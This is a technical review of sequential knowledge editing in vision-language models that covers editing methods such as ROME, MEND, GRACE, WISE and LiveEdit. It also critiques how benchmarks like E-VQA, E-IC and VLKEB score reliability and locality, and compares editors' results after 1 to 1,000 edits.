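# Lifelong and sequential knowledge editing of vision-language models

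## What does it mean to edit a vision-language model again and again?

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text and produces text in reply. Its knowledge of the world is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and some of that knowledge is wrong from the start or goes out of date. Retraining can correct it but takes a great deal of computation. Knowledge editing takes less computation. It changes a small part of the model, or attaches something to it, to correct one particular answer while leaving everything else unchanged. Sequential editing, also called lifelong or online editing, repeats this on the same model for as long as corrections keep arriving.

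### The parts of the model

Nearly all the models in this literature have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector converts those vectors into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then takes the image vectors and the question together and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, write the language model's input as [P(E(image)), Embed(question)], where E is the vision encoder, P is the projector and Embed is the lookup that gives each token its vector.

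Projectors differ considerably between models. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the three models used in most editing tests. LLaVA-1.5 uses a plain two-layer network as its projector and passes on all the visual features. BLIP-2 uses a small transformer, the Q-Former, which compresses the image into a fixed number of vectors. MiniGPT-4 keeps the Q-Former and adds one trained linear layer after it.

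The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to the vector at every position in the input. Attention carries information from one position to another. The feed-forward part works on each position separately: a first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a vector k, and a second matrix W turns k into the output v. So

W k = v.

Many editors rest on reading this equation as a memory, in which W stores a value v for each key k.

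This reading goes back to work on text-only models. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled 160 hidden units from a 16-layer language model and showed human annotators the 25 text openings that activated each unit most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every unit. One unit responded to passages about television shows, and another to military phrases ending in "base". In the upper layers, a unit's top predicted word matched the word that followed its strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. But hundreds of units in a layer are active at once, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit in it. The memory therefore doesn't keep each fact in a separate place, which matters for editing.

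Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model accounted for most of that effect.

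ROME then writes a new fact into one such layer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it runs short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the keys that result, which gives k′. It next searches for an output vector v′ that makes "Paris" the likely answer. What remains is to find a new matrix W′ that satisfies W′k′ = v′ exactly and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

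W′ = W + (v′ − W k′) uᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k′ / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′).

Here C = KKᵀ summarises the keys K that ordinary text produces, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Because uᵀk′ = 1, the new matrix returns v′ for k′. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v′ − W k′) multiplied by the number uᵀk, so it stays the same only if that number is zero. The change is a low-rank update, specifically rank one, because it is a single column vector times a single row vector.

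How well this carries over to images is less clear. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, but a question such as "What is this?" contains no name, because the image supplies the subject. Chen and colleagues cite this as one reason that methods that locate a fact and then edit it are poorly suited to visual questions.

### One edit, and then the next

An edit consists of an image, a question and the answer that the model should now give. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "ladder" when shown a picture of a barrier. Fine-tuning, the simplest editor, computes the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, "barrier", given that picture and question. It then calculates which direction to move each adjustable weight to raise that probability, and moves the weights a small step in that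 direction. Chen and colleagues repeat this step 25 times for each edit. Afterwards the model answers "barrier" when given the same picture and question.

A vision-language model's mistake might come from its vision side or its language model, and an editor can change either. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2, 99.4% of edits with the editor MEND succeeded when it changed the language model, but only 65.2% did when it changed the vision side. They suggest that a change near the output affects the answer directly, whereas a change on the vision side affects it only through what the language model receives.

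Now a second correction arrives. In sequential editing the editor does not return to the original model. It starts from the model that already calls the barrier a barrier. Chen and colleagues write the rule as

modelₜ = Editor(modelₜ₋₁, editₜ), for t = 1, 2, 3, …

where model₀ is the original vision-language model, or backbone, and editₜ holds the t-th image, question and answer. If the editor works by changing a matrix W, the matrix after t edits is W₀ + ΔW₁ + … + ΔWₜ, and every later input passes through the whole sum. If the editor keeps its corrections outside the weights, "model" in the rule means the backbone together with a store that has grown by one item.

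Sequential editing is easily confused with single editing and batch editing. Single editing makes one correction, tests it, and restores the original model before making the next. A single-editing test with 1,000 edits examines 1,000 models, each with one correction, while a sequential test examines one model with all 1,000. Batch editing makes many corrections in one operation, so the method can take all of them into account before changing the model. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), a study of sequential editing in text-only models, gives MEMIT, a successor to ROME, as an example of batch editing. Batch and sequential editing can be combined by applying one batch after another. Unlike single editing or a single batch, sequential editing makes each edit without information about later ones, and early edits must still hold after all the later ones. The number of edits made between an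 edit and its test is called the edit gap.

Research on editing vision-language models is recent, and the 2023 study that Cheng and colleagues presented as the first on editing multimodal language models covered only single edits. In 2024, Huang, Zhong and colleagues ran four editors through successive edits in *VLKEB* and tested them with increasing gaps between edit and test. That September, *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* extended the 2023 benchmark to sequences of 10 and 20 edits, including some that mixed questions with captions. In November, Chen and colleagues introduced LiveEdit, which keeps each edit in its own small module, and tested it on up to 1,000 edits. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no research on lifelong editing of vision-language models existed. That claim is too strong given the two earlier studies, though their test was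 much longer. Their narrower statement, that they knew of no editor designed specifically for lifelong use in these models, is easier to accept. As late as May 2026, Li and colleagues still called the area under-explored, and their main experiments used BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, both small models by current standards.

### What a good edit has to do

An edit that fixes one answer may work only for the exact wording of the question, or it may make the model call every tall metal object a barrier. Researchers therefore score edits on several measures. Huang and colleagues illustrate these with an edit that makes a model identify a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo. For each measure, the table gives an example of a question that could be put to the model after that edit.

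| Measure | Image | Question | The model passes if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited picture of Messi | "Who is this footballer?" | "Ronaldo" |
| Text generality | The same picture | "What is the name of the player shown here?" | "Ronaldo" |
| Image generality | A different picture of Messi | "Who is this footballer?" | "Ronaldo" |
| Text locality | None | "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" | As it did before the edit |
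| Image locality | A picture of some other footballer | "Who is this footballer?" | As it did before the edit |
| Portability | The edited picture of Messi | "In which country does this player play?" | "Saudi Arabia", where Ronaldo plays |

Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model answers as the edits require. In a sequence, Chen and colleagues average it over every edit made so far and test the latest model on all the questions, so an edit that worked at first but was later lost counts as a failure. Generality measures whether the correction holds when the question or the image changes but the meaning does not. The rewording can be slight. In an example from *ComprehendEdit* (2024), another benchmark for multimodal editing, "What color is the floor?" becomes "What color is the ground?". Papers often use "modal" or "multimodal" generality and locality to mean the image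 generality and image locality in the table.

Locality compares the model's answers before and after an edit without checking whether they are correct. As *ComprehendEdit* points out, a wrong answer passes if the edit leaves it unchanged.

Portability is the most demanding measure because the model has to combine the edited fact with something it already knew. The chain of facts can be longer than in the table. For example, a question about the capital of the country where the player works would need one more link.

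### Three datasets

Most sequential tests draw their edits from three collections. Cheng and colleagues published two of them, E-VQA and E-IC, in 2023 as parts of the MMEdit benchmark. E-VQA consists of questions about images, with 6,346 edits for training the editors that need it and 2,093 for testing. E-IC asks for captions and has 2,849 edits for training and 1,000 for testing. The edits correct real mistakes, because they come from entries in two older datasets, VQAv2 and COCO Caption, that models had handled badly. Chen and colleagues find that editors generally do worse on E-IC because a caption is a full sentence about the whole picture.

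To test generality, Cheng and colleagues used a language model, ChatGLM, to reword the questions in E-VQA and used 20 manually written prompts for the captions in E-IC. They generated the alternative images from COCO captions with an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. To test locality, they took questions from two unrelated datasets, Natural Questions for text and OK-VQA for images. Neither E-VQA nor E-IC tests portability.

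Huang and colleagues built VLKEB in 2024 partly in answer to those choices. They argue that a generated image may not show the same thing as the original, in which case a failed generality test is weak evidence about the edit. VLKEB uses real photographs from MMKG, a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) that attaches several images to each person, place or thing. Software picked pairs of similar images, and people checked that each pair showed the same subject from different angles or with different appearances. The locality images resemble the edited ones, which makes the locality test harder than in older datasets. The dataset has 8,174 edits, 5,000 for training and 3,174 for testing, and 4,819 portability questions that take one to four steps of reasoning.

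VLKEB's edits introduce invented answers, whereas E-VQA's correct the model's errors. One VLKEB edit has the model identify a picture of Wichita Falls, a city in Texas, as Fort Smith, a city in Arkansas. The advantage of an invented answer is that the model is unlikely to give it by luck or from earlier training. A high score on VLKEB therefore shows that an editor can overwrite what a model has learned, whether or not it is true.

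### Editors that change the original weights

Most of the editors in later tests began as methods for text-only language models and were then adapted to vision-language models. Li and colleagues divide them into editors that modify the model's parameters and editors that leave the parameters unchanged. This difference matters more in a long sequence than for a single edit, because all edits share the same weights when the editor modifies parameters.

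The fine-tuning baseline has two versions. FT-L adjusts the last layer of the language model until the model gives the desired answer. FT-M does the same on the visual side and leaves the language model unchanged, so answers to questions without an image cannot change. FT-M tunes the projector in LLaVA-1.5 and the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, according to the settings listed by Chen and colleagues, although they describe it as tuning the visual encoder.

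MEND starts from the same gradient as fine-tuning, which gives the direction to move the weights to make the new answer more likely, and passes it through small networks that turn it into a more targeted change. The networks can be small because the gradient of a weight matrix for a single token is a column vector times a row vector, and they process those two vectors instead of the full matrix. They are trained beforehand on example edits to the unedited model, with an objective that rewards successful edits and penalises side effects. In sequential editing, they must still produce good edits after earlier edits have moved the weights away from those they were trained on.

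AlphaEdit belongs to the same family as ROME. It computes a change ΔW for the new fact, then removes every component that would affect a chosen set of keys. The result satisfies ΔW k = 0 for each key k in the set, so the layer's output for k does not change. Only keys in the set are protected. Li and colleagues, who adapted the method to vision-language models, filled the set with samples from E-VQA and E-IC to cover images as well as text.

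### Editors that keep the original weights

SERAC stores the edits in a memory outside the model. A classifier compares each incoming question with the stored edits, and if one seems relevant, a second, smaller model answers with that edit included in its input. All other questions go to the original model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the smaller model has only 125 million parameters.

IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, along with retrieved worked examples similar to the edit, and relies on the unchanged model to follow them. Huang and colleagues left IKE out of their sequential tests because it needs the relevant edit supplied with every question, which they considered unrealistic in practice, but Li and colleagues included it in theirs.

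GRACE attaches a list of key-value pairs to one layer of the model. Each key is the internal vector that an edited question produced at that layer, and each value is a replacement output that leads to the corrected answer. When a new input produces a vector close enough to a stored key, GRACE substitutes the matching value. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

WISE copies one feed-forward matrix and writes the edits into the copy. For each input, it measures how much the two matrices' outputs differ and uses the copy only when the difference is large. Over a long sequence, it spreads the edits across different subsets of the copy's weights and merges them later, so that the edits do not all change the same weights.

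RECIPE trains a generator that converts each edit into a short series of vectors, which go in front of the question as if they were words. These vectors take up less room than a written-out edit and need not correspond to real words. A retriever, trained with the generator, finds the stored edit relevant to a given question.

LEMoE adds experts, small trained modules that change the model's internal state for certain inputs. It trains a new expert for each batch of edits and freezes the earlier ones. Each expert has a key vector, and LEMoE routes each input to experts according to how well it matches their vectors. Freezing keeps an old expert unchanged, but inputs meant for it may still be routed to newer experts instead.

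LTE falls between the groups because it changes the model's weights only once, before the first edit. In that step, it fine-tunes the whole language model to follow a correction placed before a question. It then stores each edit as text, and an off-the-shelf text retriever fetches the edits that seem relevant.

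## How are lost edits and side effects measured, and what do the scores hide?

Most of the editors described above can make a single correction successfully. They differ in how much of that correction remains after many more edits. Researchers measure this in several ways, and the same editor can score very differently depending on the measure.

### Three ways to test a long sequence

Researchers usually average the final model's results over all the edits, as Chen and colleagues do for sequences of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits. The average shows how many corrections work at that point, which is what someone running the model needs to know, but not why the others fail. A score of 50 could mean that the model learned every correction and then lost half, or that half never worked. The invented scores below show both cases for two editors that each make four batches of edits.

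| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A, just after each batch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Editor A, after all four | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Editor B, just after each batch | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Editor B, after all four | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50 |

With editor A, the model forgets. With editor B, it forgets nothing, but new edits increasingly fail to take hold.

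A test with a growing edit gap, like the one Huang and colleagues ran, isolates forgetting by taking an edit that worked at first and repeating the question after more and more later edits. Any drop in the score must come from those later edits, because nothing else has changed. Editor A's score on its first batch would drop from 100 to 10 as the gap grew. Editor B's score would stay flat, which looks like success. If the test follows only edits from the start of the sequence, it does not reveal that editor B has almost stopped working by the end.

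Researchers can also compare the earliest edits with the latest in the final model. For editor A, the earliest edits score 10 and the latest score 100, while editor B has the reverse, so the comparison distinguishes the two. With real editors, however, a model may both forget old edits and become harder to edit. These effects shift the comparison in opposite directions, so early and late edits may end up with similar scores.

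The way out is to score each batch when the editor makes it and again after every later batch. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, did this with Llama-3-8b, a text-only model. They split 100 corrections into five batches of 20 and applied them with MEMIT. The first batch scored well initially and then declined sharply, and MEMIT also became less effective at making new edits. It had both problems, which a final average could not have shown. (With 20 edits to a batch, a single answer moves the score by five points, so the direction is more reliable than any one value.)

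Li and colleagues define reliability in yet another way:

reliability = (1/T) Σₜ 1[modelₜ gives the required answer to edit t],

where T is the number of edits and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This formula tests each edit immediately after the editor makes it, at an edit gap of zero. Editor A would score 100. As written, then, the formula cannot detect forgetting.

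Li and colleagues' published scores probably come from a different calculation. For MEND on BLIP-2 and E-IC, they report a reliability of 100 after one edit and 0.00 after 100 edits. If both runs began with the same edit, counting that edit's initial success would have raised the second figure to at least 1. These scores fit better with testing all the edits after the last one. The research group zjunlp, which maintains the editing software EasyEdit, prescribes this method for sequences of factual edits, and Li and colleagues built their experiments on EasyEdit.

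### Unchanged since when?

Locality compares answers before and after editing, but in a sequence "before" can mean before the first edit or before the latest one. Chen and colleagues use the original model:

locality = average over unrelated inputs x of 1[modelₜ(x) = model₀(x)].

Li and colleagues' formula uses the model one step earlier:

locality = average over steps t and unrelated inputs x of exp(−KL(pₜ(·|x) ‖ pₜ₋₁(·|x))).

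Here pₜ(·|x) is the set of probabilities that the model, after edit t, gives to the possible next tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when they are identical, which gives a score of 1, or 100 on the scale used in the tables.

When a model drifts slowly, its score depends heavily on whether it is compared with the original model or with the model before the latest edit. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 on an unrelated yes-or-no question, and each edit lowers that by 0.005. After 100 edits the probability is 0.40, and the model has answered "no" since the 81st. Chen and colleagues' formula compares the final answer with the original model's, so it gives 0. Li and colleagues' formula compares the model before and after each edit. The largest divergence, when the probability falls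 from 0.900 to 0.895, is about 0.00014, and the average score over all 100 steps is 99.99. If this formula compared the final model with the original instead, the divergence would be 0.75 and the score 47.

The average also nearly hides a sudden break. If the third edit cuts the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.10 and later edits leave it there, that step scores 17 and the other 99 steps score 100. The average is 99.2, although the model now gives the wrong answer with confidence. Comparing neighbouring steps helps find which edit did the damage, but it measures the accumulated damage poorly.

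Li and colleagues do compare their edited model with the original elsewhere, in a plot of its internal vectors for unrelated inputs. After 100 and 500 edits, these vectors largely overlapped with those from before editing. Their main locality scores may not follow the formula. After one edit to BLIP-2, the text-locality scores of various editors include 52.63, 63.16, 84.21, 89.47 and 94.74, which are 10, 12, 16, 17 and 18 nineteenths as percentages. The percentage of 19 tokens that stayed the same would take exactly these values, while a score based on KL would match them only by coincidence. Such a count could use either reference model, so it is unclear how far the formula's weakness affects the published results.

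Locality scores also depend on which unrelated questions are tested. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) argues that multimodal tests overstate success because they rely on inputs that are chosen at random or bear little resemblance to the edit. Some of Li and colleagues' results support this. The few unrelated image questions whose answers changed after editing had images with an average similarity of 0.32 to the edited image, compared with 0.06 where the answer stayed the same. The original model had also been less sure of the answers that changed, with a smaller margin between its top two candidates. A locality test made up of dissimilar images and easy questions would therefore miss the answers most likely to change.

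### An average that the unedited model can beat

Papers often combine reliability, the two kinds of generality and the two kinds of locality into one average, but a model with no edits gets a perfect locality score. Chen and colleagues include an unedited model in their ablation, a set of runs with parts of their method removed. The table compares that model with three editors after 1,000 edits, all on BLIP-2 and E-VQA.

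| | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 20.57 | 19.03 | 14.17 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 50.75 |
| FT-L | 45.10 | 34.62 | 35.42 | 48.42 | 41.24 | 40.96 |
| FT-M | 40.40 | 31.46 | 27.85 | 100.00 | 27.44 | 45.43 |
| MEND | 15.84 | 14.35 | 17.73 | 91.74 | 70.17 | 41.97 |

All three editors average less than the unedited model, as do LEMoE, at 31.67, and TP, which adds one neuron for each edit, at 14.21. The unedited model's score of about 51 is the baseline for judging editors on this dataset, but the main comparison omits it.

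FT-L and MEND have nearly equal scores by this average, but they fail in opposite ways. FT-L more than doubles the share of edited questions that the model gets right, but it also changes over half of the model's unrelated answers. MEND preserves most unrelated text answers, but the model does worse on the edited questions than it did before editing. "Worse than not editing" is plainly true of MEND. Whether it is true of FT-L depends on how much weight the side effects deserve, which the average implicitly sets by giving locality two-fifths of the total.

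FT-M always scores 100 on text locality because it leaves the language model unchanged. It would score 100 even if the edits had ruined the model's vision. Li and colleagues also got 100 when they restricted their own method to the vision encoder and the projector. This guaranteed score puts FT-M ahead of FT-L when all five measures are averaged, by 45.43 to 40.96. Without text locality, FT-L leads by 39.10 to 31.79.

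### Scoring with the correct answer supplied

Reliability scores can also hide errors that would appear when the model writes freely. Each token that a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so a wrong first word usually spoils the rest. Many editing tests avoid this with teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training, in which the scorer supplies the correct preceding tokens whatever the model would have written.

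If the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each word is one token, the scorer first checks whether the model's top prediction is "Wilhelm". It then supplies "Wilhelm" and checks for "Conrad", then supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" and checks for "Röntgen". A model that would have answered "Marie Curie" can still get two out of three tokens right, because each later name is easy to guess from the names already supplied.

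Yang and colleagues measured how much this and other shortcuts inflate the results for text-only models. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and made single edits to three models. Reliability on QAEdit averaged 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under conditions closer to ordinary use.

They then changed the conditions separately, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama-3-8b. Each column of results includes the changes made in the columns to its left, and all figures are percentages.

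| Editor | Customary scoring | Instructions added to the question | Model writes its own tokens | Another model judges the answer | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

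Letting the model write its own tokens lowers scores by 8 to 38 points. Letting it also decide when to stop causes a larger further drop for every editor except GRACE, whose score is already near zero by then. The usual scoring checks only as many tokens as the correct answer contains, but edited models often continue past that point. One correctly answered "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd", and another repeated Röntgen's name over and over. Yang and colleagues count such answers as failures, which is fair for a product but harsh as a measure of knowledge, because a model that repeats the right name has learned the edit even if it doesn't stop there.

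The inflation matters more because it affects some editors more than others. Without it, GRACE falls from near the top of the table to the bottom, and WISE loses 80 points while ROME loses 43. Both GRACE and WISE are designed for long sequences of edits.

Sequential editing makes the gap more serious. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 80.2% under the usual scoring and 19.5% under realistic scoring. Realistic reliability averaged 9.3% across all editors and models, and only fine-tuning, at 40.5%, stayed well above that. GRACE kept a perfect locality score on all three models, but its reliability was about 2%, so it scored much like an unedited model.

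### Do the multimodal tests score this way?

At least some published scores appear to rely on token-level teacher forcing. zjunlp describes EasyEdit's original scoring this way, and added Yang and colleagues' method as an alternative in March 2025. Li and colleagues evaluated every editor in their comparison with EasyEdit's pipeline.

Their definition of reliability allows only a pass or a fail for each edit, so the score after one edit should be 0 or 100. Yet for one edit to LLaVA-1.5 on E-IC, they report 47.06 for AlphaEdit and 94.12 for IKE, which are 8/17 and 16/17. Several generality scores in the same test are also multiples of 1/17. They seem to have scored a 17-token caption token by token. Free generation cut off at 17 tokens could also produce these fractions, but teacher forcing is more likely given the software.

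The evidence is weaker for Chen and colleagues' tests. They define an edit as a correction to an answer that the model gets wrong, and they too define reliability as pass or fail, so an unedited model should score 0, but it scores 20.57. Either BLIP-2 already answers some of the E-VQA questions correctly or the scorer gives partial credit. The caption results suggest partial credit. After 1,000 edits to BLIP-2 on E-IC, SERAC, LTE and RECIPE all have a reliability between 43.0 and 44.5. These editors work in quite different ways, so they are unlikely to reproduce nearly the same share of captions word for word. More likely, their scores include a shared baseline of words that the model predicts correctly with or without the edit. These results don't establish whether the scorer supplied the correct tokens.

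Any such inflation should be larger for captions than for short answers. If the answer is the single token "barrier", there are no earlier answer tokens to supply, and the score omits only what the model would have written next. In a caption, each supplied word helps the model predict the one after it. A reliability in the forties on E-IC may therefore mean that all the edits have been lost, whereas the same score on one-word answers would mean that many of them still work.

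## How much edited knowledge survives 10, 100 and 1,000 edits?

To test LiveEdit, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark that compares it with eight general editors after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits from E-VQA, VLKEB and E-IC. They used three backbones, LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), MiniGPT-4 (7 billion) and BLIP-2 (2.7 billion), which gives 36 tests per editor. LiveEdit still has a reliability of 92.93 on E-VQA with LLaVA-1.5 after 1,000 edits. The results of the other eight editors vary far more.

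These eight methods differ in how much preparation they get. FT-L, FT-M and TP have none and take 25 training steps for each edit. LEMoE takes 100 steps. MEND, SERAC, LTE and RECIPE train for up to 200,000 steps before the first edit. The spread that Chen and colleagues report for each average of the five measures never exceeds 1.6 points, so differences of 20 or 50 points are not noise.

### From one edit to 1,000 on LLaVA-1.5

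The table shows the general editors' results with LLaVA-1.5 on E-VQA. The generality columns give the score after one edit and then after 1,000.

| Editor | Reliability, 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | Text generality, 1 and 1,000 | Image generality, 1 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 93.88 | 90.57 | 79.67 | 71.39 | 87.98, 59.83 | 80.25, 57.41 |
| FT-M | 87.29 | 84.90 | 82.90 | 69.57 | 76.11, 56.34 | 53.23, 44.07 |
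| MEND | 91.23 | 3.58 | 2.22 | 0.04 | 90.05, 0.05 | 91.29, 0.05 |
| TP | 35.95 | 32.71 | 29.37 | 16.56 | 36.12, 16.80 | 28.65, 15.65 |
| LEMoE | 93.60 | 91.95 | 42.41 | 30.80 | 92.77, 25.75 | 89.99, 24.32 |
| SERAC | 89.33 | 88.09 | 88.08 | 85.57 | 83.72, 75.58 | 84.97, 82.01 |
| LTE | 94.16 | 92.83 | 88.92 | 83.93 | 93.57, 82.55 | 93.59, 81.34 |
| RECIPE | 91.37 | 90.22 | 89.86 | 87.00 | 86.51, 76.81 | 87.73, 83.09 |

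MEND makes single edits about as well as FT-L, but after ten edits its reliability falls to 3.58. The unedited BLIP-2 scores 20.57, so a model that had merely lost its edits would still get some of the questions right. A score near zero means that the model can no longer answer properly.

LEMoE also collapses, but later. After ten edits it outperforms every general editor except LTE, so it would look like a good choice in a test that stopped there. After 100 edits it has lost more than half of its reliability. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its routing, which weakens old experts as new ones are added, and to each expert overfitting its own batch.

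FT-L declines gradually, losing 3 points between 1 and 10 edits, 11 between 10 and 100, and 8 between 100 and 1,000. The average loss per additional edit falls from about a third of a point to about a hundredth. SERAC, RECIPE and LTE lose between 4 and 10 points over the whole sequence. TP also ends low, but it starts at 35.95, so its low final score is mostly due to edits that never worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that the single neuron TP adds for each edit cannot hold the visual information.

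Generality usually falls along with reliability, but not always by the same amount. RECIPE loses 4 points on the original questions and 10 on reworded ones, and SERAC loses 4 and 8. Both have to match a question to the right stored edit, which probably becomes harder with different wording and a larger store. FT-M's image generality is already 34 points below its reliability after one edit, so its weakness on new images is not caused by the length of the sequence. Much of what it learns applies only to the particular picture.

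### The same editors on other models and tasks

These results hold for one backbone and one dataset. The next table gives reliability after 1,000 edits in all nine combinations, rounded to one decimal place.

| Editor | LLaVA-1.5: E-VQA | VLKEB | E-IC | BLIP-2: E-VQA | VLKEB | E-IC | MiniGPT-4: E-VQA | VLKEB | E-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 71.4 | 68.1 | 59.8 | 45.1 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
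| FT-M | 69.6 | 53.4 | 49.2 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 15.8 | 37.2 | 6.5 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 49.3 |
| TP | 16.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 26.0 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| LEMoE | 30.8 | 68.0 | 34.5 | 19.7 | 34.7 | 43.5 | 25.1 | 39.5 | 50.6 |
| SERAC | 85.6 | 60.9 | 52.9 | 83.4 | 53.6 | 43.1 | 84.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| LTE | 83.9 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 89.3 | 61.7 | 44.5 | 81.9 | 64.3 | 51.3 |
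| RECIPE | 87.0 | 62.0 | 53.1 | 85.0 | 54.6 | 43.0 | 85.3 | 58.2 | 47.0 |

MEND collapses on LLaVA-1.5 for the two question-answering datasets but not for captions, where its reliability is 54.39. On BLIP-2, by contrast, it does worst on captions, where reliability falls from 94.96 to 7.15 after only ten edits. After 1,000 edits, its reliability on BLIP-2 is still 15.84 on E-VQA and 37.22 on VLKEB. On MiniGPT-4, reliability declines but does not collapse on any dataset. So neither the backbone nor the task alone predicts whether MEND will collapse.

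RECIPE, SERAC and LTE are nearly stable only on E-VQA. On VLKEB with LLaVA-1.5, RECIPE falls from 92.67 after one edit to 83.92 after 10, 73.97 after 100 and 62.00 after 1,000, and ends below FT-L. Chen and colleagues say that editors of this type struggle when edits have similar text but different images. The datasets fit this explanation, since E-VQA's questions ask about many different things, whereas a VLKEB question such as "Who is this footballer?" could belong to many edits. Such overlap is likely to become more common as the store grows.

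Fine-tuning depends on the backbone in a different way. On E-VQA with BLIP-2, FT-L's reliability is 52.86 after one edit, 53.77 after ten and 52.47 after 100, before it drops to 45.10. It changes little over the first 100 edits because FT-L often fails from the start. FT-M starts at 91.70 on the same test but ends lower than FT-L, at 40.40. With LLaVA-1.5, the two methods finish within two points of each other. The results may differ between backbones because FT-M changes a different component in each.

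Chen and colleagues publish the unedited model's reliability only for BLIP-2 on E-VQA, so this is the only combination for which we can calculate how much of each editor's improvement remains. After 1,000 edits, RECIPE keeps about 94% of the improvement it showed after one edit, SERAC 93%, LTE 91%, FT-L 76% and FT-M 28%. MEND, TP and LEMoE keep none. However, FT-L's improvement after one edit was less than half as large as RECIPE's.

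*ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the earlier benchmark's figures for LLaVA-1.5, so it does not independently confirm them. The paper also reports a new run of plain fine-tuning as a comparison for its own method. On VLKEB, this run reached a reliability of 79.16 after 1,000 edits, 11 points above FT-L, but it changed most answers to unrelated questions. A single figure for "fine-tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used.

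### Why the caption scores level off

On E-IC, almost all of the retrieval editors' decline happens within the first ten edits. RECIPE's reliability on LLaVA-1.5 falls from 84.45 to 56.00 after ten edits, 53.23 after 100 and 53.11 after 1,000. SERAC declines in nearly the same way. After 1,000 edits, the two differ by at most 0.2 points on every backbone, scoring about 53 on LLaVA-1.5, 47 on MiniGPT-4 and 43 on BLIP-2. Partial credit, already the likely explanation for the BLIP-2 scores, would account for all of these scores.

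The drop at ten edits supports this reading. Suppose that one of the ten edits still works as well as it did alone, and that the other nine earn only the partial credit that remains at 1,000 edits. The expected reliability is then

0.1 × (reliability after 1 edit) + 0.9 × (reliability after 1,000 edits).

For RECIPE on BLIP-2, the formula gives 0.1 × 85.20 + 0.9 × 43.02 = 47.24, and the reported figure is 47.26. For SERAC, it gives 47.68, and the reported figure is 47.69. On the other two backbones, the formula comes within 0.25 points of the reported figures for both editors.

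An editor that could not tell ten stored edits apart would succeed one time in ten. Requests for captions read much the same whatever the image shows, so an editor that relies on the text might retrieve the same edit for all ten images and be right once. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that a caption has to cover the whole picture, may apply to some editors. It fits RECIPE and SERAC less well, because they handle a single caption well and adding nine more edits does not increase the information in each caption.

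MEND's 54.39 on captions with LLaVA-1.5 is only about a point above RECIPE and SERAC, so MEND probably left the model working without preserving many of the edits.

FT-L has the highest caption reliability of the eight methods after 1,000 edits on all three backbones, but that too may have little to do with the individual corrections. On BLIP-2, its reliability rises with the number of edits, from 45.02 after one to 53.61 after 1,000. Training on hundreds of captions may teach the model how captions in this dataset are usually worded, which would raise its partial-credit scores on all of them.

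### Medical models

Medical questions provide a separate test of these patterns. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) built M3Bench, a benchmark of 16,276 questions and 1,398 images, mainly X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly and had it write its own answers. An unedited model therefore scores zero on reliability, with none of the partial credit that makes the caption results harder to interpret.

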